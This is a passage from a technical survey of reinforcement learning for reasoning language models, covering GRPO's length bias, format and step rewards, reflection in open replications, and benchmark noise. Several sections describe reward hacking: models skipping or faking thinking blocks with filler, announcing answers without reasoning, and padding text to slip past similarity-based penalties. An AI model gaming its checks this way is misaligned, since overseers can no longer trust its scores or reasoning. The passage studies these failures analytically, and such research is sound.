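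They also counted reflective phrases in the responses of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that most were in responses with wrong answers. This is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because the model solved only 33.0% of MATH-500 with the same template in the group's later tests. About two thirds of its responses would be wrong anyway, so most reflection would occur in wrong responses even if it had no effect. The model may also reflect more on hard questions. A fair test compares responses with and without reflection to the same question, as the group later did with R1-Zero.

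The February study also questioned whether longer responses mean more reflection. It trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if the checker could not parse it, 0.1 if it was well formatted but wrong, and 1 if it was right. Responses first became shorter and then much longer, a pattern that other projects had interpreted as the aha moment. Until step 88, the model was mostly learning to earn the 0.1, which it could do by finishing within the token limit and using the answer tags. It then began trying more combinations per response, which earned the larger reward and made the responses longer. In a second run, on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the number of reflective phrases did not follow response length. That run was unfinished at publication, so the result covers only the early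 part of training.

### GRPO's length bias

Response length can also grow because of the GRPO bias mentioned earlier, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. Ignoring clipping, every token in response $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G} \cdot \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage, $|o_i|$ the number of tokens in the response and $G$ the size of the group. Take a group with two right and two wrong answers, so that each wrong answer has an advantage of −1, and suppose that one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. The table leaves out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for both.

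| Wrong answer | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole response | Dr. GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.0005 | −0.5 |

Now suppose the two responses were identical until the short one ended and the long one continued with "wait". GRPO penalizes ending ten times as heavily as writing "wait", although both led to a wrong answer. The probabilities of all next tokens must add up to 1, so if the two choices were equally likely before, "wait" becomes more likely and ending becomes less likely. The model has learned to keep writing when it is failing, without any evidence that writing more helps.

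For right answers the effect is reversed, and a short one gets a larger boost per token than a long one. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the two pressures have equal total strength. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the bias usually matters little in GRPO but is more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. The pressures needn't cancel, however, if the model can tell which problems it is likely to fail, because it can then give short responses to easy problems and long responses to hard ones. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. The vision model in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) lists objects in crowded images. Early in training its shorter responses were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so the same weighting pushed it towards listing too few objects.

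*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by $|o_i|$. The table uses a constant of 1,000. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. Both wrong answers now get the same penalty per token, which favors neither ending nor "wait".

To test the change, the group trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with a plain outcome reward. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing once progress slowed. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy did not drop. The shorter wrong answers match the derivation's prediction, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the length term.

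One drawback of the correction is that a long response now contributes ten times as much to the update in total as a short one, as the last column of the table shows. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* also notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) examines a related choice, averaging over all the tokens in a group together. With this method, wrong answers dominate the update if they are longer than right ones. The paper finds neither this method nor per-response averaging fully satisfactory.

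Implementations of PPO have the same bias as GRPO. The Sea AI Lab group inspected five open-source implementations, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Many early reports of growing chains of thought came from code with this flaw.

The length bias from per-response averaging is probably not the main reason for R1-Zero's long responses. In the group's measurements, DeepSeek-V3-Base's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its right ones 621, a ratio of 1.67. R1-Zero's averaged 8,206 and 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. A bias that mainly lengthened wrong answers should have raised the ratio, though the averages leave out responses that hit the length limit, so the true ratio may be higher. Long responses also appear without per-response averaging. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in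 *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with equal weight on every token, and its responses on AIME 2024 still averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

### Higher accuracy without more reflective words

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried zero RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using PPO and about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for no answer, and reflection earned no reward. They tracked how often the model wrote "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however".

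| Benchmark | Base model (%) | After zero RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| TheoremQA | 17.1 | 43.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) | 2.4 | 19.7 |

Training almost doubled average accuracy but did not make "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively" meaningfully more common. The base model already used "recheck", and its frequency barely changed. Some of the accuracy gain may come from overcoming poor prompting, since the base model's score of 2.4% on multiple-choice questions suggests that it often gave no answer.

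Response length fell, then rose, and never exceeded the base model's. Yeo and colleagues noticed that as length rose, the model's KL divergence from the base model, which their training setup penalized, fell. The later growth may therefore have been a return to the base model's behavior under that penalty. They used OpenRLHF, one of the libraries with the length bias, so the bias does not guarantee long responses either.

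They offer two explanations for the missing reflection. A model with 7 billion parameters may be too small to develop it quickly, or Qwen's developers may have trained it on so many short worked solutions that it had settled into a terse style. Size alone cannot explain the result, since a Qwen model less than half as large did start to verify and backtrack when trained on Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). The task probably matters too. The obvious method in Countdown is to try a combination, see that it misses and try another, while many MATH problems can be solved by a single straight derivation.

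Yeo and colleagues also looked for the source of reflective text. They used an AI search engine and found teaching pages that model reflection. One describes a student who rushes through $x + 7 = 10$, writes $x = 2$, substitutes it back, gets $9 = 10$ and realizes she made a mistake. They then had GPT-4o list typical reflective phrases, such as "Wait, does that check out?", and searched for similar passages in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use in pretraining. Many of the matches were forum threads in which several people proposed approaches, objected and corrected one another.

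They suggest that long chains of thought may originate in human dialogue of this kind. The search makes this plausible by showing that suitable text exists, but it doesn't show that the text caused the behaviour. Forum threads are common in OpenWebMath, as Yeo and colleagues point out, so a search for almost any conversational phrase would find a lot of them. Testing for causation requires changing the training data and then training a model on it.

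### Teaching Llama to backtrack

Gandhi and colleagues ran such a test on two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown with PPO for 250 steps. A typical puzzle gives the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, which the player can reach with $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models played poorly at first. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

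GPT-4o-mini then counted four behaviours in the models' responses:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result, for instance against the target.
- Backtracking is explicitly dropping an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting is splitting the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target to the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviors before training, at much higher rates than Llama, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until one worked. It still searched and stopped at the right answer, but a keyword count or a judge looking for explicit checks would have recorded a decline in verification.

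To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the team taught some of them to the models before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown puzzles under instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others. The team fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such solutions and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

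Two control datasets contained no reasoning. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other filled the chain with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. After priming with either dataset, Llama ended at roughly 30–35%, about where it had ended without priming, so extra length alone did not help it. Priming with an empty chain of thought harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

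Most surprisingly, Llama did just as well after priming on a dataset in which every solution was wrong as after priming on correct solutions. The wrong solutions showed the right kinds of behaviour but failed to reach the target. This result makes sense if priming supplies a procedure. A failed attempt can still show how to compare a result with the target and abandon a dead end, and the outcome reward can then teach the model which attempts succeed. A designer with a weak model therefore doesn't need examples with right answers, at least in a game like this one.

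When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Either of the last two persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

Countdown examples are narrow training data, so the team also tried more general text. They sorted OpenWebMath documents by whether they contained the four behaviours and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten documents that contained the behaviours. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, this Llama matched Qwen. A second Llama, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few of the behaviours, improved little.

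This is the best evidence that pretraining text can prepare a model to learn from an outcome reward, although the enriched set resembled a modern model's reasoning traces more than ordinary web pages. The paper's main text describes the rewriting as preserving whatever behaviours the documents contained, but its appendix reports that the rewriting model was explicitly instructed to include them in the enriched set and had no such instructions for the other. The original OpenWebMath contained little verification or backtracking.

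All of this priming relied on text from a stronger model. *SkillFactory* avoids this by rearranging a model's own samples into examples of verifying and retrying, then fine-tuning the model on them before reinforcement learning.

### Does the reward create reflection or amplify it?

Most of this evidence favours amplification. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce tokens that the model samples, so it cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in a response. Base models that reflected before reinforcement learning did well on Countdown, and changing Llama's training data changed what it could learn. The Sea AI Lab group found something similar in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B from an average of 3.3% to 6.8% on five benchmarks. When the same model was first pretrained further on mathematical web pages and then on questions joined to their solutions,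 reinforcement learning raised it from 0.14% to 20.7%. The model that started lower gained more, so the score before training was a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could amplify.

Kou and colleagues tracked how often the word "wait" appeared during the development of OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions. The word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main pretraining stage and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Someone who saw only this last increase could mistakenly conclude that the reward created the habit.

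Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reflection words more common, however. When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps, "wait" became slightly rarer. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A longer token limit made no real difference. The outcome reward reinforced whatever helped the model score or happened to accompany success, so a word that did neither could disappear.

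The case that reinforcement learning creates reflection is stronger if "create" means more than making a word appear for the first time. In OLMo-3's run, "wait" followed 47.1% of planted errors before reinforcement learning and 73.7% afterwards. It also followed 25.4% of correct steps, up from 19.9%. The model already used the word, but training made it a better signal of a mistake, which is closer to self-verification than using it more often would be. An outcome reward was enough to produce that improvement, though only one model and arithmetic errors were tested. These results don't show whether training lets a model solve problems that its base model could never solve. The pass@1024 results from the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero run address that question more directly.

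The two readings are also hard to tell apart when a behaviour is very rare. In one of the 18 zero-RL runs that Kou and colleagues examined, the model did acquire "wait". The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model wrote it about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly to open what looked like real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." This could be called either a more than hundredfold increase or a new behaviour.

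If that base model wrote groups of 16 responses, each 1,000 tokens long, "wait" would appear in about one group in 27. With an outcome reward alone, the response containing it is reinforced only if its answer scores above the group's average. With a bonus for the word, that response gets an advantage of +3.87 in an otherwise tied group, even if there was nothing to correct. A bonus can therefore make reflective text common in a model that almost never produced it, much faster than an outcome reward could teach the model when to use it.

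## Format and step rewards in the small open replications

DeepSeek-AI released R1's weights but not its training code or data, so anyone replicating the run had to write their own reward function. Several open projects did so in early 2025, with models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them reward correct answers, but they differ in what other terms they add to the reward.

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on Countdown and advertised the experiment as costing less than $30. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one recipe to ten base models from four families. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) applied a deliberately simple recipe to models of up to 32 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025)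 is more a toolkit than a training run, and developers choose from its list of reward functions. By May 2025, Hugging Face had finished only the first of three planned steps, reproducing the small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output.

| Project | Starting model | Task | Outcome reward | Format reward | Other terms | Reflection reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Developer's choice; one demo uses a 1.5B model distilled from R1 | Maths, programming | Correct answer, or success rate on code tests | Tags, with partial credit | Optional step and length rewards, among others | None, only benchmark scores |
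| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 3B | Countdown | 1 if right | Adjustable credit for a wrong answer in tags | None | Self-verification and search at 3B; no reasoning at 0.5B |
| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Knights and knaves | +2 right, −1.5 wrong, −2 missing or unreadable | +1 or −1 | None | Slow rise in "check" and "verify" |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | School and competition maths | 1 or 0 | None | None | Varies by model family |
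| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base, 7B and 32B | Maths and other reasoning | Rule-based answer check | None | None | Longer responses |

Oumi (2025), an open-source training library, distributes a slightly modified copy of TinyZero's reward function. The function takes the last pair of answer tags on the last line of the response, checks that the equation inside uses each given number exactly once, and evaluates it. A correct equation scores 1. Anything else inside the tags receives the format score, which is 0 by default in Oumi's copy. This simple reward still has gaps, because empty tags also receive the format score and the function does not check for reasoning.

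The arithmetic check misreads decimals because it finds numbers by searching for runs of digits. It reads 1.5 as a 1 and a 5, so given the numbers 1, 5 and 6 and a target of 9, a model could submit 1.5 × 6 and get full marks. A model would have to produce such an answer by chance before training could reinforce it, so the flaw may never have mattered.

### Open-R1's tag check and step reward

Two of Open-R1's reward functions have spread to other projects. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, writes them out in essentially this form:

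$$r_{\text{tag}} = 0.25\,(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{steps}} = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{3}\right)$$

Each $t$ corresponds to one of the four tags (opening and closing, for the reasoning and for the answer) and is 1 if that tag appears exactly once, and 0 otherwise. The partial credit lets a model learn the format one tag at a time, whereas an all-or-nothing check would give no reward until all four were in place. The tag count ignores the order of the tags and the text between them, so four tags in the wrong order with nothing inside still score 1. This is one reason to pair this reward with a second one that matches the entire layout.

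A format check can also fail because of the prompt. Hugging Face warns that the chat template of DeepSeek's distilled models adds the opening thinking tag itself. The checker receives only the model's output, so it finds no opening tag and fails the response. If every response in a group fails, the format term cancels and has no effect on training. But if one response opens a second thinking block, it passes, and GRPO reinforces the duplicate tag. Hugging Face tells users to override the template. Xie and colleagues instead recommend putting the opening tag in the prompt, because this makes the format much easier for a base model to follow. Either approach works if the checker is written for it.

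In the step reward, $k$ is the number of step markers in the response. A text pattern matches phrases such as "Step 1:", items in numbered or bulleted lists, and transition words such as "First," and "Next,". Three markers earn the full reward.

Suppose the question is how many rolls a baker has left after baking 12 trays of 8 and selling 50. One response reasons as follows and answers 50:

> Step 1: Read the problem carefully. Step 2: Work out the answer. Step 3: Check the result.

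Another answers 46 after this reasoning:

> 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 50 = 46. Adding back, 46 + 50 = 96, which matches.

If both responses use the tags correctly and the rewards have equal weights, the first gets 0 for accuracy, 1 for tags and 1 for steps, and the second gets 1, 1 and 0. Both total 2, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. A keyword count would also find a "check" in the first response, which contains no arithmetic, and miss the real check in the second. Lowering the weight on the step reward gives the second response a higher total. It doesn't help when all the answers in a group are wrong, because the markers alone can then determine the advantages.

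*CLR-voyance* uses the step reward only with its 1.5-billion-parameter model, to stabilize early training, and omits it for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. This use is modest, and more defensible than using the reward to teach a model to reason.

*StructReward* rewards steps for their results rather than their headings. Its checker extracts a local result from each step and matches it, in order, to the results in a reference solution. Each reference result can be matched only once, and steps that repeat a matched result or match nothing receive no reward. The three headings in the example would therefore score zero. However, someone has to supply a worked solution for every question, and a correct solution by an unusual route may go unrewarded. The method also has no obvious way to reward self-correction as such, since a check that confirms an earlier result looks like a redundant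 copy.

### The dispute over format rewards

Xie and colleagues made their format reward strict because the model kept exploiting earlier versions. It skipped the thinking block, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly, or went back to thinking after it had already answered. Sometimes it filled the block with phrases like "thinking process here", which closely resemble the placeholder text in the prompt. Guessing is an easy shortcut in these puzzles, because with three islanders, each a knight or a knave, a blind guess is right one time in eight.

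The final rules require that each tag appear exactly once and in order, that the thinking block contain genuine reasoning, and that the checker be able to extract the conclusion. Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable". This is optimistic, because the check relies on text patterns and can exclude known filler phrases but cannot recognize genuine reasoning.

The checker reads the answer only after the format passes. If it treats a badly formatted response as having no readable answer, the totals are:

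- 3 for a right answer in the right format
- −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format
- −1 for the right format with no readable answer
- −3 for the wrong format, whatever the answer

A right answer with a missing tag therefore scores well below a wrong answer with all its tags.

Zeng and colleagues report that a rigid format requirement, such as putting the answer in a box, penalizes exploration, lowers the performance a model can eventually reach and often causes overthinking, particularly in base models that struggle to follow instructions. The scores above may explain why. If a weak model solves a problem but omits a tag, the update makes both the solution and the reasoning behind it less likely. Early in training, such a model may produce few right answers, and most of those may be penalized for their format. Zeng and colleagues dropped the format term and gave their weaker models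 a simpler prompt.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also dropped the format reward. It used PPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as DeepSeek's own zero-RL run and beat that run's scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond with a tenth of the training steps. A format reward is evidently unnecessary for that model. The two runs differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that removing the format reward helped.

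These positions conflict less than they seem to. Logic-RL started from an instruction-tuned model, which can follow a strict format from the first training step and so loses few good answers to format errors. Xie and colleagues found that the corresponding base model trained almost identically, but it was a Qwen model, and Qwen's base models already behave much like chat models. The warning from Zeng and colleagues applies mainly to models like Llama and Mistral. Even within the Qwen family, Xie and colleagues had trouble with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which kept writing Python code that broke the format, and penalizing the code did not fully stop it.

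One reason to keep some format reward is that a model may drop its chain of thought if it can guess the answer or reach it by a shortcut. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models on two algorithmic puzzles. On one of them, the model began to leave out its reasoning when only the answer was rewarded, so the paper added a small bonus for a thinking block and a valid answer.

*In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports three GRPO runs that separate the two terms. The runs used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

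| Reward | Responses in the right format (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8 → 100.0 | 22.8 → 2.5 |
| Accuracy only | 39.0 → 6.2 | 25.8 → 33.5 |
| 0.7 accuracy + 0.3 format | 39.0 → 83.8 | 25.8 → 32.5 |

When only format was rewarded, accuracy had already fallen to 6% by step 20. The model mostly abandoned the tags when only accuracy was rewarded. The weighted sum improved both, contrary to the author's prediction that the easy reward would crowd out the hard one. There was only one run of each kind, and each evaluation used 50 questions, so the difference between 33.5% and 32.5% is too small to interpret, but the format-only collapse to 2.5% is too large to dismiss. The same problem can arise in ordinary training, because when every answer in a group is wrong, only the format reward can distinguish them. A developer who adds a format reward should therefore choose questions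 the model can sometimes solve. Zeng and colleagues independently found that zero RL fails when the questions are too hard for the base model.

### Penalties for particular format hacks

Instead of making one format check ever stricter, a designer can add a separate penalty for each known hack. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, where an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had documented two hacks. A model would announce the answer in its thinking block with no reasoning before it, or it would write its reasoning outside the block. Their reward is

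$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The binary term is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 when both the answer and the format are wrong. The definition doesn't cover a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful hack would produce.

$P_{\text{answer}}$ penalizes thinking text that announces the answer prematurely. A small language model converts the thinking text and a list of giveaway phrases, such as "the correct answer is", into vectors that represent their meaning. If the thinking text is similar enough to any phrase, the penalty equals the similarity. A block that contains only the answer will be very similar, but following the answer with a paragraph of irrelevant medicine will probably lower the similarity, so padding is an obvious way to avoid the penalty. $P_{\text{structural}}$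 is a fixed penalty for too many words before the opening tag. It would not penalize reasoning placed after the closing tag.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 health questions from another benchmark. For each model, they compared a version with the penalties to one without them. The results were mixed:

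- Qwen's hacking rate fell from 23% to 5% on the exam questions and from 45% to 20% on the other benchmark.
- Llama's fell from 11% to 6% on the exam questions, but the original model, before any fine-tuning, had hacked only 3% of the time.
- On the other benchmark, Llama's hacking rate rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

The hacking rate also comes from the same detectors as the penalties. They check for similarity to the giveaway phrases and for words before the opening tag. A model that learned to evade them would get a lower hacking rate without reasoning any better, and the paper's independent measures don't settle whether this happened. Fifteen people preferred the penalized Llama's responses to the original model's more than five times as often as the reverse, but that comparison mixes the effect of the penalties with the effect of fine-tuning on worked examples.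 Two language models also graded the responses, but the correlation between their format scores for the penalized Llama was only 0.02.

Larger models find format hacks as well. The Ring-Zero project met one at 104 billion parameters.

### Verification and backtracking across model families

Most of the open replications used Qwen models, which already showed reflection before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell what the reward added. Zeng and colleagues chose their ten models to avoid this problem. They trained all ten with the same settings on about 8,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded only correct answers.

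To measure reasoning behaviour, they had GPT-4o mark each response to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration (working through the possible cases). They adapted this scheme from Gandhi and colleagues and preferred it to counting keywords, which they found only weakly related to real reflection. The measure is the share of responses that contain each behaviour at least once. In the table, accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks.

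| Base model | Change in behaviour during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold | 11.3 → 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold; verification rose noticeably | 18.5 → 36.1 |
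| Qwen2.5-7B | Little change from a high starting level | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Little change from a high starting level | 45.9 → 61.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Low throughout | 5.3 → 18.6 |

The Mistral-Small result is among the best evidence that an outcome reward alone can make self-checking common in a model that rarely did it. In one example of self-verification, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. Llama's increase is also notable because Gandhi and colleagues' smaller Llama had shown little verification or backtracking on Countdown without priming. The larger model or the maths questions may explain the difference.

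The measure is biased towards longer responses, which have more chances to contain a behaviour at least once. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and this fourfold increase could account for much of a three- to fourfold rise in verification. Length is a less convincing explanation when a behaviour goes from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in half of them. GPT-4o's labels also don't show whether a check changed the answer.

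Accuracy gains also did not track changes in reasoning behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B gained 16 points with little change in its behaviour, while Llama gained 11.4 points as its verification became much more frequent. Mistral-7B-v0.1 rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, yet many of its responses ran to the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Someone looking only at response length would have mistaken this for longer reasoning.

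Logic-RL offers a warning about the alternative, counting words. Xie and colleagues compared the scores of puzzle responses with and without particular words. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher, and those containing "recheck" scored lower, which Xie and colleagues interpret as "recheck" diminishing the model's reasoning ability. A simpler explanation is that the model writes "recheck" when a puzzle is hard. The spelling "reevaluate", without the hyphen, also went with lower scores, and a hyphen cannot make anyone reason better. (The unhyphenated form hardly ever appeared, so its score rests on very few responses.)

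Their word counts over time are more useful. "Check" and "verify" gradually became more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, and the model already showed some reflection and verification at step 10. Responses grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, so part of the rise may just reflect longer text. Xie and colleagues conclude that there was probably no sudden "aha moment". The model did learn the task. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 19% to 89%, and it solved puzzles with eight islanders after training on puzzles with three to seven.

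### The Groningen comparison

None of the five projects compared simple and complex rewards directly. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, did so on a small scale. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K questions, with six responses per question, and repeated each setting five times with different random seeds. The three rewards were:

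- **Default:** 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format.
- **Cosine-penalty:** 0.8 for accuracy, 0.05 for format, 0.1 for a length term and 0.05 for avoiding repetition.
- **Complete:** 0.7 for accuracy, the same three extra terms, and 0.1 for the step reward, $\min(1, k/3)$.

Under all three rewards, a response in the wrong format earned nothing. On about 1,300 test questions, the default reward reached 48.4%, the cosine-penalty reward 22.8% and the complete reward 29.9%.

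Pradipta concludes that less is more, and attributes the failures to conflicting objectives. The length term may be a more specific cause. It uses the curve of a cosine length reward that Open-R1 also offers, but in the thesis a longer response always scores higher, whether it is right or wrong. A wrong answer gets −0.9 at zero length and −0.1 at 500 tokens, and a right one gets 0.8 and 1.8. The term has a weight of only 0.1, but it matters when every attempt at a question is wrong. If the model solves about 22% of questions, all six attempts will be wrong at least 23% of the time, and the ranking in those groups depends almost entirely on length and slightly on repetition. This would train the model to make its wrong answers longer. Three of the five cosine-penalty runs collapsed, and Pradipta found long responses with no content in them.

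The high learning rate may have made the results worse. It was 5 × 10⁻⁵, 125 times the rate in Logic-RL. A bad reward signal does more damage when each update is large, so at a lower rate the same rewards might have not helped, but done no harm.

The complete reward includes the step term and everything in the cosine-penalty reward, and it scored 7 points higher, though with large variation between runs, so the thesis does not show that the step reward was harmful. The step reward did produce steps, since nearly all responses under the complete reward contained step markers, but so did 64.9% of responses under the default reward, which gave no credit for them. The thesis also reports an accuracy of roughly 48–52% for responses with step markers in every setting. If nearly all responses under the complete reward had markers, the accuracy of those responses would have to be close to the overall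 29.9%, so one of the reported figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

None of the rewards produced much checking. Verification phrases appeared in fewer than 1.2% of responses, and attempts at self-correction in 0.4% with the default reward and 5.8% with the complete one. Pradipta suggests that a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be too small for such checking. But Zeng and colleagues saw verification increase in a Qwen model of the same size, so the easy questions, the short training or the keyword search may instead explain the low rates.

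The thesis's best model, at 48.4%, scored lower than the untrained model did under another prompt. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.7% on GSM8K before any reinforcement learning and 74.4% after training that rewarded only correct answers. Much of the thesis model's apparent gain over the base model may come from learning a prompt and format that the base model handled badly.

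### How far scores move without a change in reward

Comparisons of rewards rely on benchmark scores, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the reward. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that maths scores are highly sensitive to random seeds, sampling settings, prompt wording and even the hardware and software used for testing. When they evaluated published models under common conditions, most reinforcement learning methods improved scores only modestly, and by much less than their developers had reported. They also found that overfitting was a particular risk on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024.

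On AIME 2024, one lucky answer raises a single-attempt score by 3.3 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues report scores for a single attempt per problem and for the average of 32 attempts. With the same sampling settings, their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% on the single attempt and 24.0% on average. Training raised the single-attempt score by 26.7 points and the average by 15.4. The single-attempt score was higher than the average for all five trained models that exceeded 10%. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but it would be much more likely if the reported checkpoints were chosen by their single-attempt scores.

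The way a program extracts the answer matters as much. The LessWrong post compared three extraction methods on 500 responses from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer each response gave. Of 140 correct responses, a strict method that read only the answer tags credited 44. A lenient method credited 135, but it also accepted 57 wrong responses because the right number appeared somewhere in the working. Taking the last number in the response was the most accurate method, crediting 128 correct responses and accepting 5 wrong ones. With strict extraction, training that only taught this model to use the tags could triple its measured accuracy.

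Separate evaluations of the same model can disagree even when scores are averaged over many responses. Hugging Face re-tested DeepSeek's distilled models on AIME 2024 with 64 responses per problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.0%, against the 70.0% DeepSeek had reported, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 50.8% against 55.5%. The smallest model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek had reported. When two projects run their own evaluations, a five-point difference between their AIME scores is therefore weak evidence that one of them had the better reward.

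## The cosine length reward and later rewards for longer thinking

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its scores rose, and some developers hoped to get better reasoning by rewarding length directly. Yeo and colleagues, however, designed their length reward, which Open-R1 and the Groningen thesis later adapted, because their models' responses had grown too long.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, and then trained both with PPO and a plain outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. Both models' responses grew longer until many reached the 14,336-token limit, and accuracy on MATH-500 eventually dropped to near zero.

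The length limit itself discourages long responses, because a cut-off response scores below average and training then makes it less likely. Yeo and colleagues saw this effect when the share of overlong responses leveled off below 100%, but the runs still collapsed. The setup may have encouraged responses to grow, because the models had just learned to imitate a wordy teacher and the training library, OpenRLHF, has the length bias that penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. DeepSeek-AI reported no such collapse for R1-Zero, which had a length limit more than twice as high.

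### The cosine reward

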